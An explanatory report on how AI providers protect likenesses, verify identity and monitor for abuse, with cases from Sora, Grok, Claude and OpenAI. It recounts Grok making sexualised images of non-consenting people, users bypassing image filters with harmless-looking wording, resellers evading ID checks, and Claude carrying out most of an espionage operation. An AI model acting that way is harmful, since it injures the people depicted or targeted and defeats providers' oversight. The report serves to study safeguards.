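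An opt-in rule also works badly for dead people, because they cannot record a cameo or complain. OpenAI's block on public figures evidently did not cover historical ones, because users made videos of Martin Luther King Jr. that the company and his estate jointly called disrespectful. In October 2025 they announced that OpenAI had paused depictions of King while it strengthened its safeguards for historical figures, as McCarty reported for Movieguide. The pause came after the videos had been made, and it helped one family, which had an organised estate to speak for it.

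By March 2026, OpenAI had given people more control over a likeness they had registered. According to OpenAI's *Creating with Sora safely* (2026), they could see and delete every video that used it, including other people's drafts, and turn on stricter settings against embarrassing scenes and major changes to their appearance.

People who had never registered their likeness were now less protected in one respect. Users could upload photographs of family and friends and animate them after attesting that those people had agreed. OpenAI applied stricter content filters to these videos than to registered likenesses, but it relied on the user's word for consent. The change has an understandable commercial reason, since a rule that blocks photographs of strangers also stops users from making a birthday video of their grandmother.

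Outsiders had little time to test the new arrangement, because OpenAI announced the next day that it was shutting Sora down. The app closed on 26 April 2026, and OpenAI's *What to know about the Sora discontinuation* gives 24 September as the end date for the API. The company cited growing demand for computing power and a shift towards robotics research, according to Engadget's *OpenAI is shutting down its Sora video generation app* (2026). Axios' *OpenAI to discontinue Sora video app* (2026) adds that downloads had fallen 45% by January and that a planned $1 billion investment by Disney fell through. Neither account suggests that problems with likenesses caused the closure.

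### How Grok flooded X

Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, has a public account on the social network X. Users can ask it to edit a picture in a conversation, and the result appears there for everyone to see. Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou (2026) point out in *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit* that an abuser previously had to find a tool, obtain a photograph, generate the image in private and then distribute it. Grok combined these steps into one public request.

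xAI did have safeguards. Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Commissioner-initiated complaints concerning X Corp.’s and X.AI LLC’s compliance with PIPEDA* (2026), the result of an investigation under Canadian privacy law, lists terms of use that banned pornographic depictions of people, filters on requests and finished images, and databases of known child abuse material. Such databases are of little help with an image that a generator has only just created. There was no consent check, and the companies argued that users bore primary responsibility for what they made. In its own privacy assessment, xAI had rated the risk from occasional sexualised deepfakes as "low". It had not assessed the public account separately.

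On 23 and 24 December 2025, xAI added a button to X that let users edit pictures, including other people's. Some users soon bypassed the filters by using innocent-sounding words, and xAI and X knew of the problem by 28 December. On 31 December, Musk posted a Grok picture of himself in a bikini. *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, a New York Times investigation (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026), reports that Grok's public account then produced more than 4.4 million images in nine days, up from 311,762 in the previous nine.

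Conger and colleagues used two AI models to find women and sexual content in 525,000 of these images, and checked some by hand. The Center for Countering Digital Hate classified 12,995 of 20,000 randomly sampled images as sexualised, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*. AI Forensics' *Grok Generating Flood of Sexualized Images of Women and Minors* (2026) covers a slightly earlier period.

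| Estimate by | Images examined | Period | What counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Forensics | More than 20,000 | 25 December to 1 January | People in minimal attire | 53% of images |
| Conger and colleagues | 525,000 | 1 to 7 January | Sexualised images of women | At least 41%, or 1.8 million of 4.4 million |
| Center for Countering Digital Hate | 20,000 | 29 December to 8 January | Sexualised images of women, men or children | 65%, or 3 million of 4.6 million |

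The center's 65% comes from a random sample of 20,000, so it should be accurate to within a percentage point. Its estimate of about 23,000 sexualised images of children is less precise because it is scaled up from only 101 found in the sample. Sampling error alone would allow anything from roughly 19,000 to 28,000.

The definitions matter much more. Particle.news' *Report Says Grok Flooded X With 3 Million Sexualized Images* notes that the center counted people in swimwear and could not judge consent, because it did not see the original photographs or the requests. Its total would include a bikini picture that an adult requested of herself. But even if nine in ten of the 1.8 million images in the lower estimate were harmless, the remaining 180,000 would be over four times the 43,000 videos on Mr. Deepfakes, one of the largest forums for sexual deepfakes, at its peak in 2023.

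### Whether the restrictions held

xAI's first technical restriction came on 8 January, more than ten days after the companies had noticed the problem. It limited image generation through the public account to paying subscribers. xAI told the Canadian commissioner that on the same day it had also stopped the account from producing sexualised deepfakes. Futurism, however, recorded on 9 January that subscribers could still undress people.

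On 14 January, X announced that Grok's public account would no longer edit pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothing, for any user in any country. Elsewhere in Grok, it promised to stop users from generating such images only where they were illegal, according to *Undressed Images Spur Regulators*. xAI later told the commissioner that it had extended its full protections to the app and website that day. Conger and colleagues found about a week later that both still let users generate sexual content in private.

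The share of the public account's images that showed people in minimal attire fell from over half to nearly 10% by mid-January, according to AI Forensics figures cited by the commissioner. X claimed that violations had fallen by about half, but the commissioner objected that X had not given the starting total. xAI said it had no reliable way to count harmful deepfakes made in its app and on its website.

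Nine Reuters reporters tested the Grok chatbot itself, using clothed photographs of themselves and one another. Irish Examiner's *Grok still produces sexualized images* reports that Grok complied with 45 of 55 requests (82%) between 14 and 16 January. In 17 of those 45 cases, the reporters had told it that the pictures would be used to degrade the person. In a second round on 27 and 28 January, it complied with 29 of 43 (67%). The fall might be a real improvement, but with so few requests it could also be chance. The reporters did not ask for full nudity, so the results provide little evidence about the filter on explicit images.

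Fontana and colleagues provide the best evidence on the public account after January. Between 19 February and 27 March, they collected about two million Grok conversations, of which 51,477 contained a generated image. They could analyse 50,041 of these and estimated that about 3% had produced non-consensual sexual imagery. Private individuals made up 22.7% of the targets.

The 3% figure is not directly comparable with the earlier 65%, since the Delft researchers counted only sexualised images of real people that a user had requested, not every picture of someone in swimwear. Their figure may also be too low, because they could not retrieve the images from 1,436 conversations, possibly because X or the users had deleted them. If all of those conversations were abusive, in addition to the roughly 1,500 already classified as abusive, the true rate would be nearly 6%. Even so, the abuse had become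 a small part of what the public account produced, though it continued throughout the five weeks.

Grok's own site remained a problem for longer. WIRED found explicit images of prominent women there, according to IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge*. xAI removed the links WIRED had found.

In June 2026, the Canadian commissioner acknowledged that the companies had added several layers of protection, including better detection of requests to alter clothing. But he concluded that the companies had not shown these protections to be effective, and recommended that they suspend the image generator until they had. The companies declined to suspend it but agreed to annual independent audits that would include statistics on effectiveness. Neither the companies nor outsiders had been able to supply such statistics for the whole service.

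xAI has meanwhile tried to shift responsibility to its users. In July it sued a man over sexualised images of adults and children, as Moon (2026), in *xAI sues Grok user for generating nonconsensual sexualized deepfakes*, reported. In November, Oregon and Virginia sued its parent company, SpaceX, and alleged that it had deliberately weakened Grok's safeguards to attract users. Dupré (2026), in *X Seems Legitimately Shaken by These Child Sex Allegations*, quotes the company's reply that abusers had worked "aggressively to circumvent our safeguards". That may describe some of them. It fits poorly with the Reuters test, in which reporters openly told Grok that the subject had not consented and usually got the picture anyway.

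### The same requests at different companies

Reuters also sent identical or nearly identical requests to OpenAI's ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Meta's Llama, and all three refused to produce any images. The reporters did not publish how many requests each rival received, so a small failure rate could have gone unnoticed. If each had received 40 requests, a chatbot that failed 5% of the time would still have had about a 13% chance of refusing them all (0.95^40). Chance can't explain a difference as large as the one between Grok and its rivals.

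A company that reliably blocks sexual edits may block little else. In *False Claims, Credible Images*, Ye, Li and colleagues (2026) gave four commercial generators the same 10,000 prompts for realistic evidence for false claims, such as a newspaper page or an official notice. They tested misinformation in general rather than the protection of likenesses, though some claims were about identifiable people.

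| Company | Sexualised edits, Reuters, January 2026 | False claims rendered as evidence, Ye and colleagues, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Google | Refused all | 55.8% |
| ByteDance | Not tested | 73.2% |
| OpenAI | Refused all | 77.0% |
| xAI | Complied with 74 of 98 | 89.4% |
| Meta | Refused all | Not tested |

When the researchers asked directly, the OpenAI and Google models identified every one of the claims as false, yet they still produced the images. Ye and colleagues conclude that safeguards check what an image shows and not what it asserts. OpenAI's safeguards therefore protect a politician well against a fake nude, but probably much less well against a fake front page announcing her arrest.

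### Businesses that sell the abuse

Nudify services are websites and apps that turn a photograph of a clothed person into a fake nude. Fontana and colleagues summarise two studies of these services. One found that many of 20 popular websites targeted women and offered to depict them in sexual positions. The other covered 29 apps and found that their features, marketing and prices encouraged customers to make such images. Marsh, in *Sexualized images on X*, quotes a post on X that asked readers whether they had ever wanted to see a neighbour without clothes.

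Voluntary safeguards can't stop nudify services, because a working filter would leave them with no product to sell. OpenAI and Google can refuse to undress people and still have a product. Even xAI, whose safeguards failed badly, reduced the abuse on its public account under enough pressure.

Providers' safeguards on hosted services also don't cover open-weight image generators. Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) note in *Seeing Is No Longer Believing* that Alibaba offers one image generator as a hosted service and has released another, Qwen-Image 2.1, with open weights.

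People can try to protect their own photographs by adding changes too faint to see, meant to make later edits fail. *BODYBENCH* (2026), a test of this defence against nudification, found that methods that work against other kinds of image editing may not work against nudification. The defence also does not help with pictures that are already online.

Safeguards at mainstream providers are useful even though specialist nudify services exist. An abuser who uses one of those services has to find it first and then distribute the picture himself. Grok removed both steps for anyone with an X account, which is probably why so many people joined in within days. Only outside pressure is effective against the specialist services, such as the European Union's ban on nudification tools. The ban took effect in the same week that Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services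 Act*, asked whether Europe enforces the rules it already has.

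## Do identity checks keep abusers out?

Identity checks probably deter casual abusers, and they make it more expensive to run accounts in bulk, but they have not kept out organised groups. In February 2026 Anthropic, which makes Claude, disclosed that it had found about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Two months later it began asking some users for a passport or similar document, yet resellers were still offering cheap access to Claude that summer. The case is stronger for checks that unlock one dangerous ability than for checks for access to the whole service, but providers have published very little about how well either works.

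An identity check establishes who is making a request, while the filters on image generators screen its content. Some people will not commit fraud or make a fake nude under their real name. Checks that include a face scan also make it harder for banned users to return, because a face is harder to replace than an email address.

### From an email address to a vetted employer

Providers can ask for several kinds of proof. The stronger ones tie the account to something that is harder to replace.

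| Check | What it ties the account to | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Email address | An inbox | Free and available in bulk |
| Phone number | A number that can receive a code | Numbers are for sale |
| Payment card | A bank's customer | The card may be stolen or belong to a middleman |
| Document with live selfie | A person with government papers | That person may be acting for somebody else |
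| Vetted organisation | An employer and its stated work | The company may be a shell, or an employee dishonest |

The first three checks establish that the customer controls an inbox, a phone number or a card, but not who the customer is. Most voice-cloning services in early 2025 used only the first. In a study of the trade in access to American models for the newsletter ChinaTalk, Zilan Qian of the Oxford China Policy Lab describes specialist businesses that supply phone numbers and foreign payment cards. Few people in this trade run the whole supply chain, so a provider that shuts down one business leaves the others intact.

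In a document check, software examines whether the document is genuine and whether the live selfie matches it. Persona, which runs these checks for both Anthropic and OpenAI, analysed more than 27 million selfies from many industries that it had rejected for signs of fraud in the first half of 2026. Antipov (2026) reports in *Паспортный контроль Claude породил странный бизнес* that 76.5% of these attempts involved no AI-generated image. Crude fakes are evidently common, and Persona catches many of them, but the count covers only the fakes it caught and so can't show how often others get through.

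Even a perfect comparison of face and document confirms only who is at the camera, not who will use the account afterwards. Intermediaries reportedly recruit real people to pass checks for others. Better detection of fakes doesn't prevent this, because the document and the face are both genuine.

### Anthropic's document check

Anthropic's identity check requires a physical government photo ID, such as a passport, driving licence or national identity card. The user may also have to take a live selfie, according to the company's help page, *Identity verification on Claude*. Anthropic does not accept scans, screenshots, digital driving licences, student cards or temporary paper documents. The check usually takes less than five minutes, and users can try again if their photo is blurred.

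Most Claude users never encounter an identity check. Anthropic may ask for identification when a user tries to reach certain capabilities, during "routine platform integrity checks", or for other safety and compliance reasons. A spokesperson described "a small number of cases" with signs of fraud or abuse, according to Biometric Update's *Anthropic adds limited biometric ID verification from Persona to Claude*. In June 2026 the company said it wanted to let people with flagged accounts appeal instead of suspending them outright, according to SC Media's *Anthropic updates privacy policy to require government ID for some users* (2026).

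The check therefore depends on monitoring, and someone whose account doesn't look suspicious may never have to show a document. Qian wrote that she could still use Claude in mainland China, where Anthropic does not offer it, without triggering the check. She is a researcher, but a fraudster who used the service sparingly might also avoid the check.

Asking suspects for identification still has an advantage over banning them, because honest customers flagged by mistake can carry on after a five-minute document check. Suppose that 1% of a million accounts are abusive, and that a detector flags 90% of those and 1% of the honest ones. It would flag 9,000 abusers and 9,900 honest customers, so banning everyone flagged would punish more innocent people than guilty ones. But an identity check can only establish that a customer isn't a bot, a child or a banned user under a new name, not whether she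 has written a scam.

Some customers say they lost their accounts because they complied with an identity check. Tech Times UK's *Some Claude Users Face ID Checks and Selfie Scans* (2026) describes a paying subscriber, a Russian citizen living in New Zealand, whose account was suspended immediately after they submitted a Russian passport. "No explanation, no warning, just suspended," the user wrote. People with Russian documents in Georgia and Armenia reported similar experiences. Anthropic supports Claude in New Zealand, and its published guidance does not name Russian citizenship as grounds for suspension. No independent evidence shows that nationality was the cause.

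Anthropic had not publicly addressed these complaints by the end of October. Its help page lists reasons it may ban someone after verification, including repeated violations of its usage policy, sign-up from an unsupported location and being under 18. Suspended users can appeal through a form, which the company's safeguards team reviews. That is a reasonable remedy for a mistake, but a customer who receives no explanation will struggle to know what to contest.

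Anthropic's identity check accepts documents from most countries, but a refugee whose only permit is a temporary paper one cannot pass it. The company suggests trying another document, or contacting it once the permitted attempts run out. It doesn't say what else it accepts from such people, which makes this advice harder to judge.

#### Who holds the passport

Users' loudest objections were about privacy. People tell chatbots about their debts, illnesses and marriages, and a document check can attach a legal name to those conversations. Anthropic says that Persona collects and holds the document and selfie. Anthropic sets how long Persona keeps them and can view the records, for example to decide an appeal, but it does not copy the images to its own systems and promises not to train models on them. Persona may use the data to verify identities and improve its fraud prevention. The privacy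 policy that took effect on 8 July also mentions a facial geometry template, which is a numerical description of the face.

Persona's reputation made these assurances harder to accept. When the messaging platform Discord announced a test of Persona's age checks in February 2026, users pointed out that Peter Thiel, a co-founder of the surveillance-software company Palantir, had invested in Persona. Security researchers then found the code for Persona's web pages exposed on US government-authorised servers, which is much less serious than a leak of passports. Biometric Update reports that Persona fixed the problem and denied working with federal agencies, including the immigration authorities. Discord dropped the test and apologised for explaining it badly.

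Discord had disclosed that more serious kind of leak four months earlier, in October 2025. It said attackers had compromised a customer-service contractor and might have obtained images of government IDs from about 70,000 users, who had submitted them to appeal decisions about their age. Anthropic also uses its identity check for appeals, so the two cases are similar. Leaving the images with Persona avoids a second copy in a customer-service system, but a breach at Persona could affect the customers of many companies at once, and people can't replace a leaked face as they can a passport.

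### Proof of identity as a key to riskier abilities

If a provider asks everyone for a passport, even people who only want help with a cover letter lose privacy in these ways. It can instead leave ordinary use open and ask for identification only from people who want restricted abilities. OpenAI has done this for computer security since 5 February 2026, when it launched Trusted Access for Cyber, which it later called Daybreak.

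OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) illustrates why a provider might check identity. A programmer who wants to repair software and a criminal who wants to break into it can both ask a model to "find vulnerabilities in my code". A filter that checks only the wording must allow both requests or block both. With information about the customer, the provider can sometimes tell them apart.

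In April, OpenAI began expanding the programme to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. It also introduced a more permissive model for customers who supplied further proof that they defended computer systems. Axios, in *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026), described this as a shift from restricting what models can do towards verifying who gets the most sensitive capabilities. OpenAI argues in *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) that risk depends on the user and the level of access as well as the model. It says it prefers objective criteria, such as identity checks, because it does not want to decide centrally "who gets to defend themselves".

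By August the programme had two tiers. Daybreak Blue removes the external filters from OpenAI's general model for approved defensive work, while Daybreak Red gives access to a model trained for tasks such as testing whether an attack on a system would succeed. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) compares them on requests for advanced work such as bypassing a login or chaining several software flaws into one attack. The general model completed 1.5% of these requests for ordinary users and 2.0% for Blue members. The specialised model completed 95.0% for Red members.

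Blue made almost no difference on this test because the general model still refuses such requests without the external filters. Someone who obtained a Blue account by deceit would gain little help with advanced attacks, though perhaps more with simpler ones. A Red account would be far more useful to a criminal, so nearly all the risk is that one goes to the wrong person.

OpenAI verifies individuals through Persona, using a government ID and other signals such as the condition of their device, according to Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access*. Applicants must also describe their professional use, and OpenAI monitors members and restricts how they may use their access. OpenAI acknowledges on its application page, *Request Daybreak Access*, that these measures are "not expected to prevent all potential misuse".

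A criminal who can't pass the check could try to steal the account of somebody who has. Since 1 September 2026, OpenAI has therefore required individual members to log in with a hardware-backed passkey, a cryptographic credential stored on a physical device. An attacker cannot easily copy it or trick the owner into typing it into a fake website. Members who refuse can still use ChatGPT but go back to standard access. The passkey does not stop members from misusing their own accounts or passing results to a friend.

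The rule is looser for organisations. When OpenAI first announced stronger logins for the programme, it let organisations attest that their own systems resisted phishing, according to *Advanced Account Security*. Self-attestation is therefore accepted even at one of the highest tiers. It is more credible from a bank with a security department and a regulator than from an anonymous customer with a cloned voice. OpenAI's *Accelerating the cyber defense ecosystem that protects us all* (2026) lists Bank of America, Cisco and JPMorgan Chase among the participants.

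Small organisations are less able to produce such credentials. OpenAI has tried to reach some of them with a $1 billion commitment that includes subsidised access and training for defenders of essential services (*Daybreak for Frontline Defenders*, 2026). Individuals can apply, but money does not solve the problem for an independent researcher who has no employer to vouch for her.

#### Matching the check to the request

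The same approach could extend beyond computer security. *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (Wybitul, 2025) proposes that providers sort sensitive knowledge into categories with experts' help and set a form of verification for each. In the paper's biology example, anyone could ask about basic facts, but instructions for a common gene-editing method would require an ID check, and details of viral surface proteins would require a biosafety certificate. Software would classify each answer as the model produced it, then check whether the user had the required credential.

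Wybitul argues that requiring credentials would make it harder to split a forbidden question into innocent-looking parts. A model may refuse to explain how to alter a virus so that it escapes the immune system, but answer narrower questions that together supply much of the same information. If the narrower questions also required a credential, users could not get those answers through clever wording alone.

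The burden on other users might be small. Wybitul estimates that even a badly calibrated system that required verification for every question about pathogens would affect only 0.85% of queries. The share of users affected could be higher, because each user asks many questions. If pathogen questions were spread at random, someone who asked 100 questions would have a 57% chance of encountering the check at least once (1 − 0.9915^100). In practice, students and biologists probably ask most pathogen questions, so far fewer people would encounter the check, but they would encounter it often.

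Whether an identity check reduces misuse depends on how the provider handled dangerous requests before. Suppose a model refuses a dangerous request and 2% of abusers get around the refusal. If the provider then starts answering verified users, and 5% of abusers obtain a verified account, more abusers succeed than before. If the provider had previously answered everyone, the same check would cut abusers' success rate from 100% to 5%.

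Wybitul argues that letting verified users make requests that a model would otherwise refuse need not hurt safety, provided that verification deters the overwhelming majority of adversaries. That condition matters a great deal for Daybreak Red, which completes requests that OpenAI's general model nearly always refuses. OpenAI accepts some added risk so that defenders can find flaws first, partly because it expects other providers and open-weight models to offer similar abilities soon. That tradeoff may well be a good one, but to judge it, outsiders would need to know how many applicants OpenAI rejects and how many approved members it later expels.

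Wybitul also acknowledges drawbacks for privacy and fairness. Linking names to sensitive questions creates a risk of surveillance, and some countries do not issue the certificates that a provider might require. He recommends logs that preserve privacy, and manual approval for people who face such barriers. Manual approval would take staff time and applicants could deceive the reviewers, but without it the scheme would exclude competent researchers because of where they live.

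### 24,000 accounts before the passport check

The largest published failure concerns distillation, which means training one AI model on the answers of a stronger one. Companies often do this legitimately with their own models. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (23 February 2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese AI developers of distilling Claude in breach of its terms and regional restrictions. It said they had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to generate more than 16 million exchanges, an average of nearly 700 per account.

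MiniMax was responsible for over 13 million of the exchanges, Moonshot AI for over 3.4 million and DeepSeek for over 150,000. According to Anthropic, the developers bought access from commercial services that resold it at scale. One such service managed more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the developers' requests with those of unrelated customers. When Anthropic banned an account, another replaced it.

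These campaigns predate the document check, which began in April. They are strong evidence that the weaker checks failed against well-funded organisations, but they provide little evidence about how well passport and selfie checks work. The total also covers only the accounts that Anthropic found and attributed to the three developers.

The case shows why providers can't treat all sign-up routes alike. Anthropic responded by tightening verification for educational accounts, security research programmes and start-ups, the routes it said people most commonly exploited to set up fraudulent accounts. All three offer benefits that give people a reason to lie about their eligibility. The more generous a programme for students or researchers is, the more impostors it attracts, but each new proof of eligibility makes it less useful to the people it is for.

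Anthropic continued to deal with illicit distillation after it introduced the document check. *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) includes illicit distillation among the operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. That period began before the check and ended after it, so the report does not show whether the check helped.

### Resale after the checks

Okta, which sells sign-up and login software, provides better evidence on the later period. It investigated the trade up to July 2026 and found more than half a dozen services on underground forums and messaging platforms, which it considered a fraction of the market. The services offered discounts of 70% to 90%.

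One reseller of access to Claude accidentally exposed its customer numbers. It had 881 users, 872 of them active, and charged between 5% and 15% of the official price. A second service had fewer than 1,000 users. Both were small compared with the 20,000-account network, but they were operating months after Anthropic introduced its document check.

Both resellers seem to have obtained access through cloud companies, which register their own customers, so a document check on Anthropic's website would probably never have applied to their accounts. The first reseller told customers that it used free credits from Amazon's cloud service, which also offers Claude. Amazon gave new customers $100 in credits and up to $100 more for completing certain tasks, and Okta thought the reseller had probably obtained access through fraudulent registrations. The second reseller attributed its discounts to credits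 for start-ups, and its documentation pointed to Google's cloud.

In its April account of trusted access, OpenAI warned that it may know less about who is using its models, and why, when customers reach them through another company's platform. It said that access to its most permissive models might come with restrictions in those cases. A provider that verifies its direct customers carefully can still depend on a partner that checks new users less strictly.

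The person behind a request is even harder to identify when they use a reseller. Feldman (2026) reports in *Inside the Black Market for America's Artificial Intelligence* that resellers take payment in yuan and forward requests through accounts registered abroad. The provider sees the reseller's account and internet address, so it learns nothing about the customers by checking the account holder's passport. Banning the account inconveniences all the customers but doesn't identify any of them.

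Most of those customers are probably not dangerous. Qian found that they included professors, students, hobbyists and technology workers who wanted a better or cheaper coding tool. The size of the trade is therefore a poor estimate of the number of fraudsters or would-be attackers. But it does indicate how easily such people could get anonymous access, since a reseller has little reason to ask what a customer plans to do.

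Formal contracts are vulnerable too. Resellers have set up shell companies in Southeast Asia, the Middle East and the United States to sign agreements with Anthropic or Amazon, according to IANS's *Underground market for Anthropic’s Claude surges in China to circumvent blockage* (2026). A company registration shows only that a legal entity exists. To find out whether the company does real work, a provider has to examine its staff, customers and owners, which takes much longer than scanning a passport.

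Free trials attract a cruder kind of abuse. Okta studied an AI video service and counted more than 105,000 sign-up attempts, probably by bots, from 251 internet addresses between June 2023 and July 2026. It did not say how many succeeded. Okta recommends requiring passkeys at sign-up and says it has not seen them in any sign-up fraud it tracks. That may be because passkeys work, or because so many services accepted an email address that fraudsters didn't need passkeys. Okta sells passkey technology, but it says passkeys would only make mass registration uneconomic and would not stop a determined person from opening an account.

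### What a verified account costs

Asking prices give a rough idea of how much the document check adds to the cost of an account. According to Antipov (2026), in *Российский IT спасают мигранты со строек. Без них Claude не открывается*, intermediaries in Russia asked 4,000 to 5,000 roubles, probably around $50 to $60, for a passed check alone. The buyer could still lose the account, because Anthropic also restricts access by location. In November 2026, sellers advertised Claude accounts in the names of Indonesian residents for 350 to 2,400 yuan, roughly $50 to $350, depending on the subscription. Antipov adds that these sellers offered no guarantee against a later ban.

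These are advertisements, not records of sales, and some sellers may be cheating their customers. Okta describes one who charged $40 for an account at the video service and had a history of defrauding buyers. If the prices are about right, though, the check is good value for the provider. Wybitul puts the cost of a commercial ID check at under $2 per user, while an evader might have to spend $50.

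For someone who loses the account after every attempt, an extra $50 per account would matter if each attempt earned $100 on average, but would matter little if each earned $1,000. Resellers can also spread the cost across customers. If 20 customers share a $350 account, each has to cover only $17.50.

The price of resold access reflects much more than the cost of getting past an identity check, so the 90% discounts don't show that the checks add nothing. Qian describes resellers who use free credits, divide one subscription among several people, or buy accounts opened with stolen cards. Some may also sell records of their customers' conversations, though she could not verify how often this happens.

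Other resellers supply weaker models than the ones they advertise. Qian cites an audit of 17 resale services, by researchers at the CISPA Helmholtz Center in Germany, that found many doing this. A model sold as Google's Gemini 2.5 scored 37% on a medical test, while the official service scored almost 84%. Reliable access to the real model may therefore cost much more than the cheapest advertisements suggest.

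Resellers appear to have plenty of accounts. Six of roughly 30 tenants in one Beijing office building sold access to Claude, according to an occupant quoted in The Information's *How China’s Token Resellers Create an Anthropic Gray Market*. IANS cites a report of tens of thousands of such businesses nationwide. Neither figure is a careful count, but both would be surprising if accounts were severely scarce.

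No public figure shows how many abusers the checks have deterred. Anthropic could publish how many people it asks for a document, how many pass, how many give up, and how many it bans after they pass. Even then, the people who give up would include both fraudsters and honest customers who dislike handing over a passport. Outsiders would have to test the checks under controlled conditions to separate the two, as researchers have done with firms that are legally required to identify their customers.

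## Does monitoring catch abusers, and how soon?

Monitoring catches some abusers whom sign-up checks miss, including spies and organised criminals, but it often catches them late. In several cases that OpenAI and Anthropic published in 2025 and 2026, the abuse had gone on for weeks or longer, and some of the abusers had already stolen data or broadcast propaganda. Outsiders can't tell how many others go unnoticed, because the companies publish cases they caught, with no estimate of the rest.

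### From a flagged request to a ban

Most monitoring starts with classifiers, which are models that score a request or an answer for signs of a particular kind of abuse. If the score passes a threshold, the software can block the answer immediately, or let it through and flag the account for review. Blocking suits content that would be dangerous for almost anyone to have. A block can also give investigators a lead. In May 2026 a classifier at Anthropic blocked a request for help with a grant application about making the chikungunya virus more transmissible. The company's investigators followed up and found a platform that served dozens of biologists in countries where Anthropic does not offer Claude.

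Other abuse looks innocent in any single conversation. A Chinese app studio used Claude to play more than 4,700 fake personas on a network of over 20 dating apps, which it advertised as fully human. The studio's instructions to the model resembled those of an ordinary role-play product. According to Anthropic, no single exchange revealed the deception or how the studio made money from it. In two weeks of April 2026, the personas sent about 2.36 million messages and talked with at least 25,000 real people.

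Providers therefore also look for patterns across accounts, such as shared payment methods, synchronised activity and near-identical prompts. Anthropic gives the example of a prompt that asks Claude to act as an expert data analyst. Anyone might send such a prompt, but tens of thousands of variations from hundreds of coordinated accounts suggest that somebody is copying the model's abilities. With methods like these, Anthropic detected one of the campaigns behind the 24,000 fraudulent accounts while it was still running, before the developer had released the model it was training.

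Human reviewers can then dismiss a flag, warn the user, ban the account, tell the police or pass the details to other companies. Sharing details helps because abusers often use several services. Anthropic found an operation in Kenya after OpenAI told it about a repeat offender on OpenAI's platform. The operator had been using Claude to write political tweets, in batches of 50, made to look like spontaneous public opinion.

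### Why most flags are wrong

Even an accurate detector produces mostly false alarms when abuse is rare. Suppose 1 in 1,000 of a provider's 1,000,000 users is abusive, and a detector catches 95% of the abusers and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else. It would flag 950 abusers (0.95 × 1,000) and 9,990 honest users (0.01 × 999,000), so only about 9% of its flags would be correct (950 ÷ 10,940).

Human review can greatly improve this. Suppose reviewers ban 90% of the abusers and 2% of the honest users they review.

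| Stage | Abusers | Honest users | Share who are abusers |
|---|---|---|---|
| All users | 1,000 | 999,000 | 0.1% |
| Flagged by the detector | 950 | 9,990 | 9% |
| Banned after review | 855 | 200 | 81% |

At five minutes per account, the reviewers would need about 912 hours, or nearly 23 weeks of full-time work for one person. They would still ban about 200 innocent people, and 145 abusers would keep their accounts.

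The provider could avoid most of that work by setting a higher threshold for flagging users. A detector that catches 70% of abusers and wrongly flags 0.1% of honest users would produce only 1,699 flags, 41% of them correct. But it would miss 300 abusers instead of 50. A company with few reviewers has a strong reason to choose the higher threshold, and its customers would probably prefer it too, since they notice wrongful bans more than missed abusers.

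How certain a provider needs to be also depends on how it plans to respond to suspected abuse. A wrongful ban can cut someone off from tools they use for work, and a mistaken report to the police can bring officers to their home.

### What providers caught, and when

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes the best-known case. A Chinese state-sponsored group had used Claude against about 30 targets, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Claude carried out 80% to 90% of the operation independently, according to *Anthropic disrupts first documented case of large scale AI orchestrated cyberattack*, a summary by the law firm Paul, Weiss. Anthropic noticed the activity in mid-September 2025 and spent about ten days mapping it and banning accounts. By then the group had broken into a few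 of its targets.

Anthropic's September 2026 report describes a comparable case involving criminals. Suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a group known for stealing data and demanding payment, used Claude to break into companies and take their records. They also stole other customers' access keys to Claude and used one for about three weeks, during which they attacked more organisations.

Outsiders noticed a Russian operation in the Central African Republic before Anthropic did. A Russian speaker in the capital, Bangui, used Claude to produce scripts and news items for a local radio station. The material was presented as the work of Central African journalists. Anthropic began its review after a tip from All Eyes on Wagner, a project that investigates the Russian mercenary group.

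OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes how an investigation into AI-generated social media posts led the company to another Russian operation, which ran a fake think tank called the International Burke Institute, supposedly based in Israel. The operators registered the institute's website in February 2025, according to Security Affairs' *OpenAI banned Russian ChatGPT accounts backing covert influence operation*, and OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it had banned their accounts.

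| Case | What the provider detected | How long it had run | Who noticed first | Harm before the ban |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese espionage | Attacks on about 30 organisations | Start unclear; noticed in mid-September 2025 | Anthropic | Break-ins at a small number of targets |
| ShinyHunters affiliates | Data theft for extortion | About three weeks on one stolen key | Anthropic | Over a terabyte taken from one company; access to tens of millions of airline passenger records |
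| Central African radio | Covert Russian propaganda | Not stated | Outside investigators | Daily broadcasts on FM radio |
| Fake Israeli think tank | Russian accounts promoting it | Website about 18 months old; use of ChatGPT may be shorter | OpenAI | Relatively small audiences |

How soon a provider needs to detect abuse depends on how quickly the abuse does harm. A propaganda outlet needs months to build an audience, so a provider can ban its operators late and still prevent most of the damage. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes two groups of accounts, probably run from China, whose social media posts had attracted little or no observable engagement.

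Data theft is much faster. In one breach, ShinyHunters affiliates went from first access to bulk theft within hours. In another, they went from a single stolen credential to full control of the victim's cloud systems in roughly three hours. If monitoring takes three weeks to find such a group, it can protect only the victims the group hasn't reached yet. The same is true of voice-cloning fraud, since a scammer posing as a grandchild may finish the phone call before anyone reviews the account.

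#### What a ban leaves in place

Banning an account removes the abuser's access to one tool, but the rest of the operation may continue. For example, OpenAI found that its models had not generated the content on the fake think tank's website, and that 34 of 36 sampled articles published there under experts' names came from elsewhere online.

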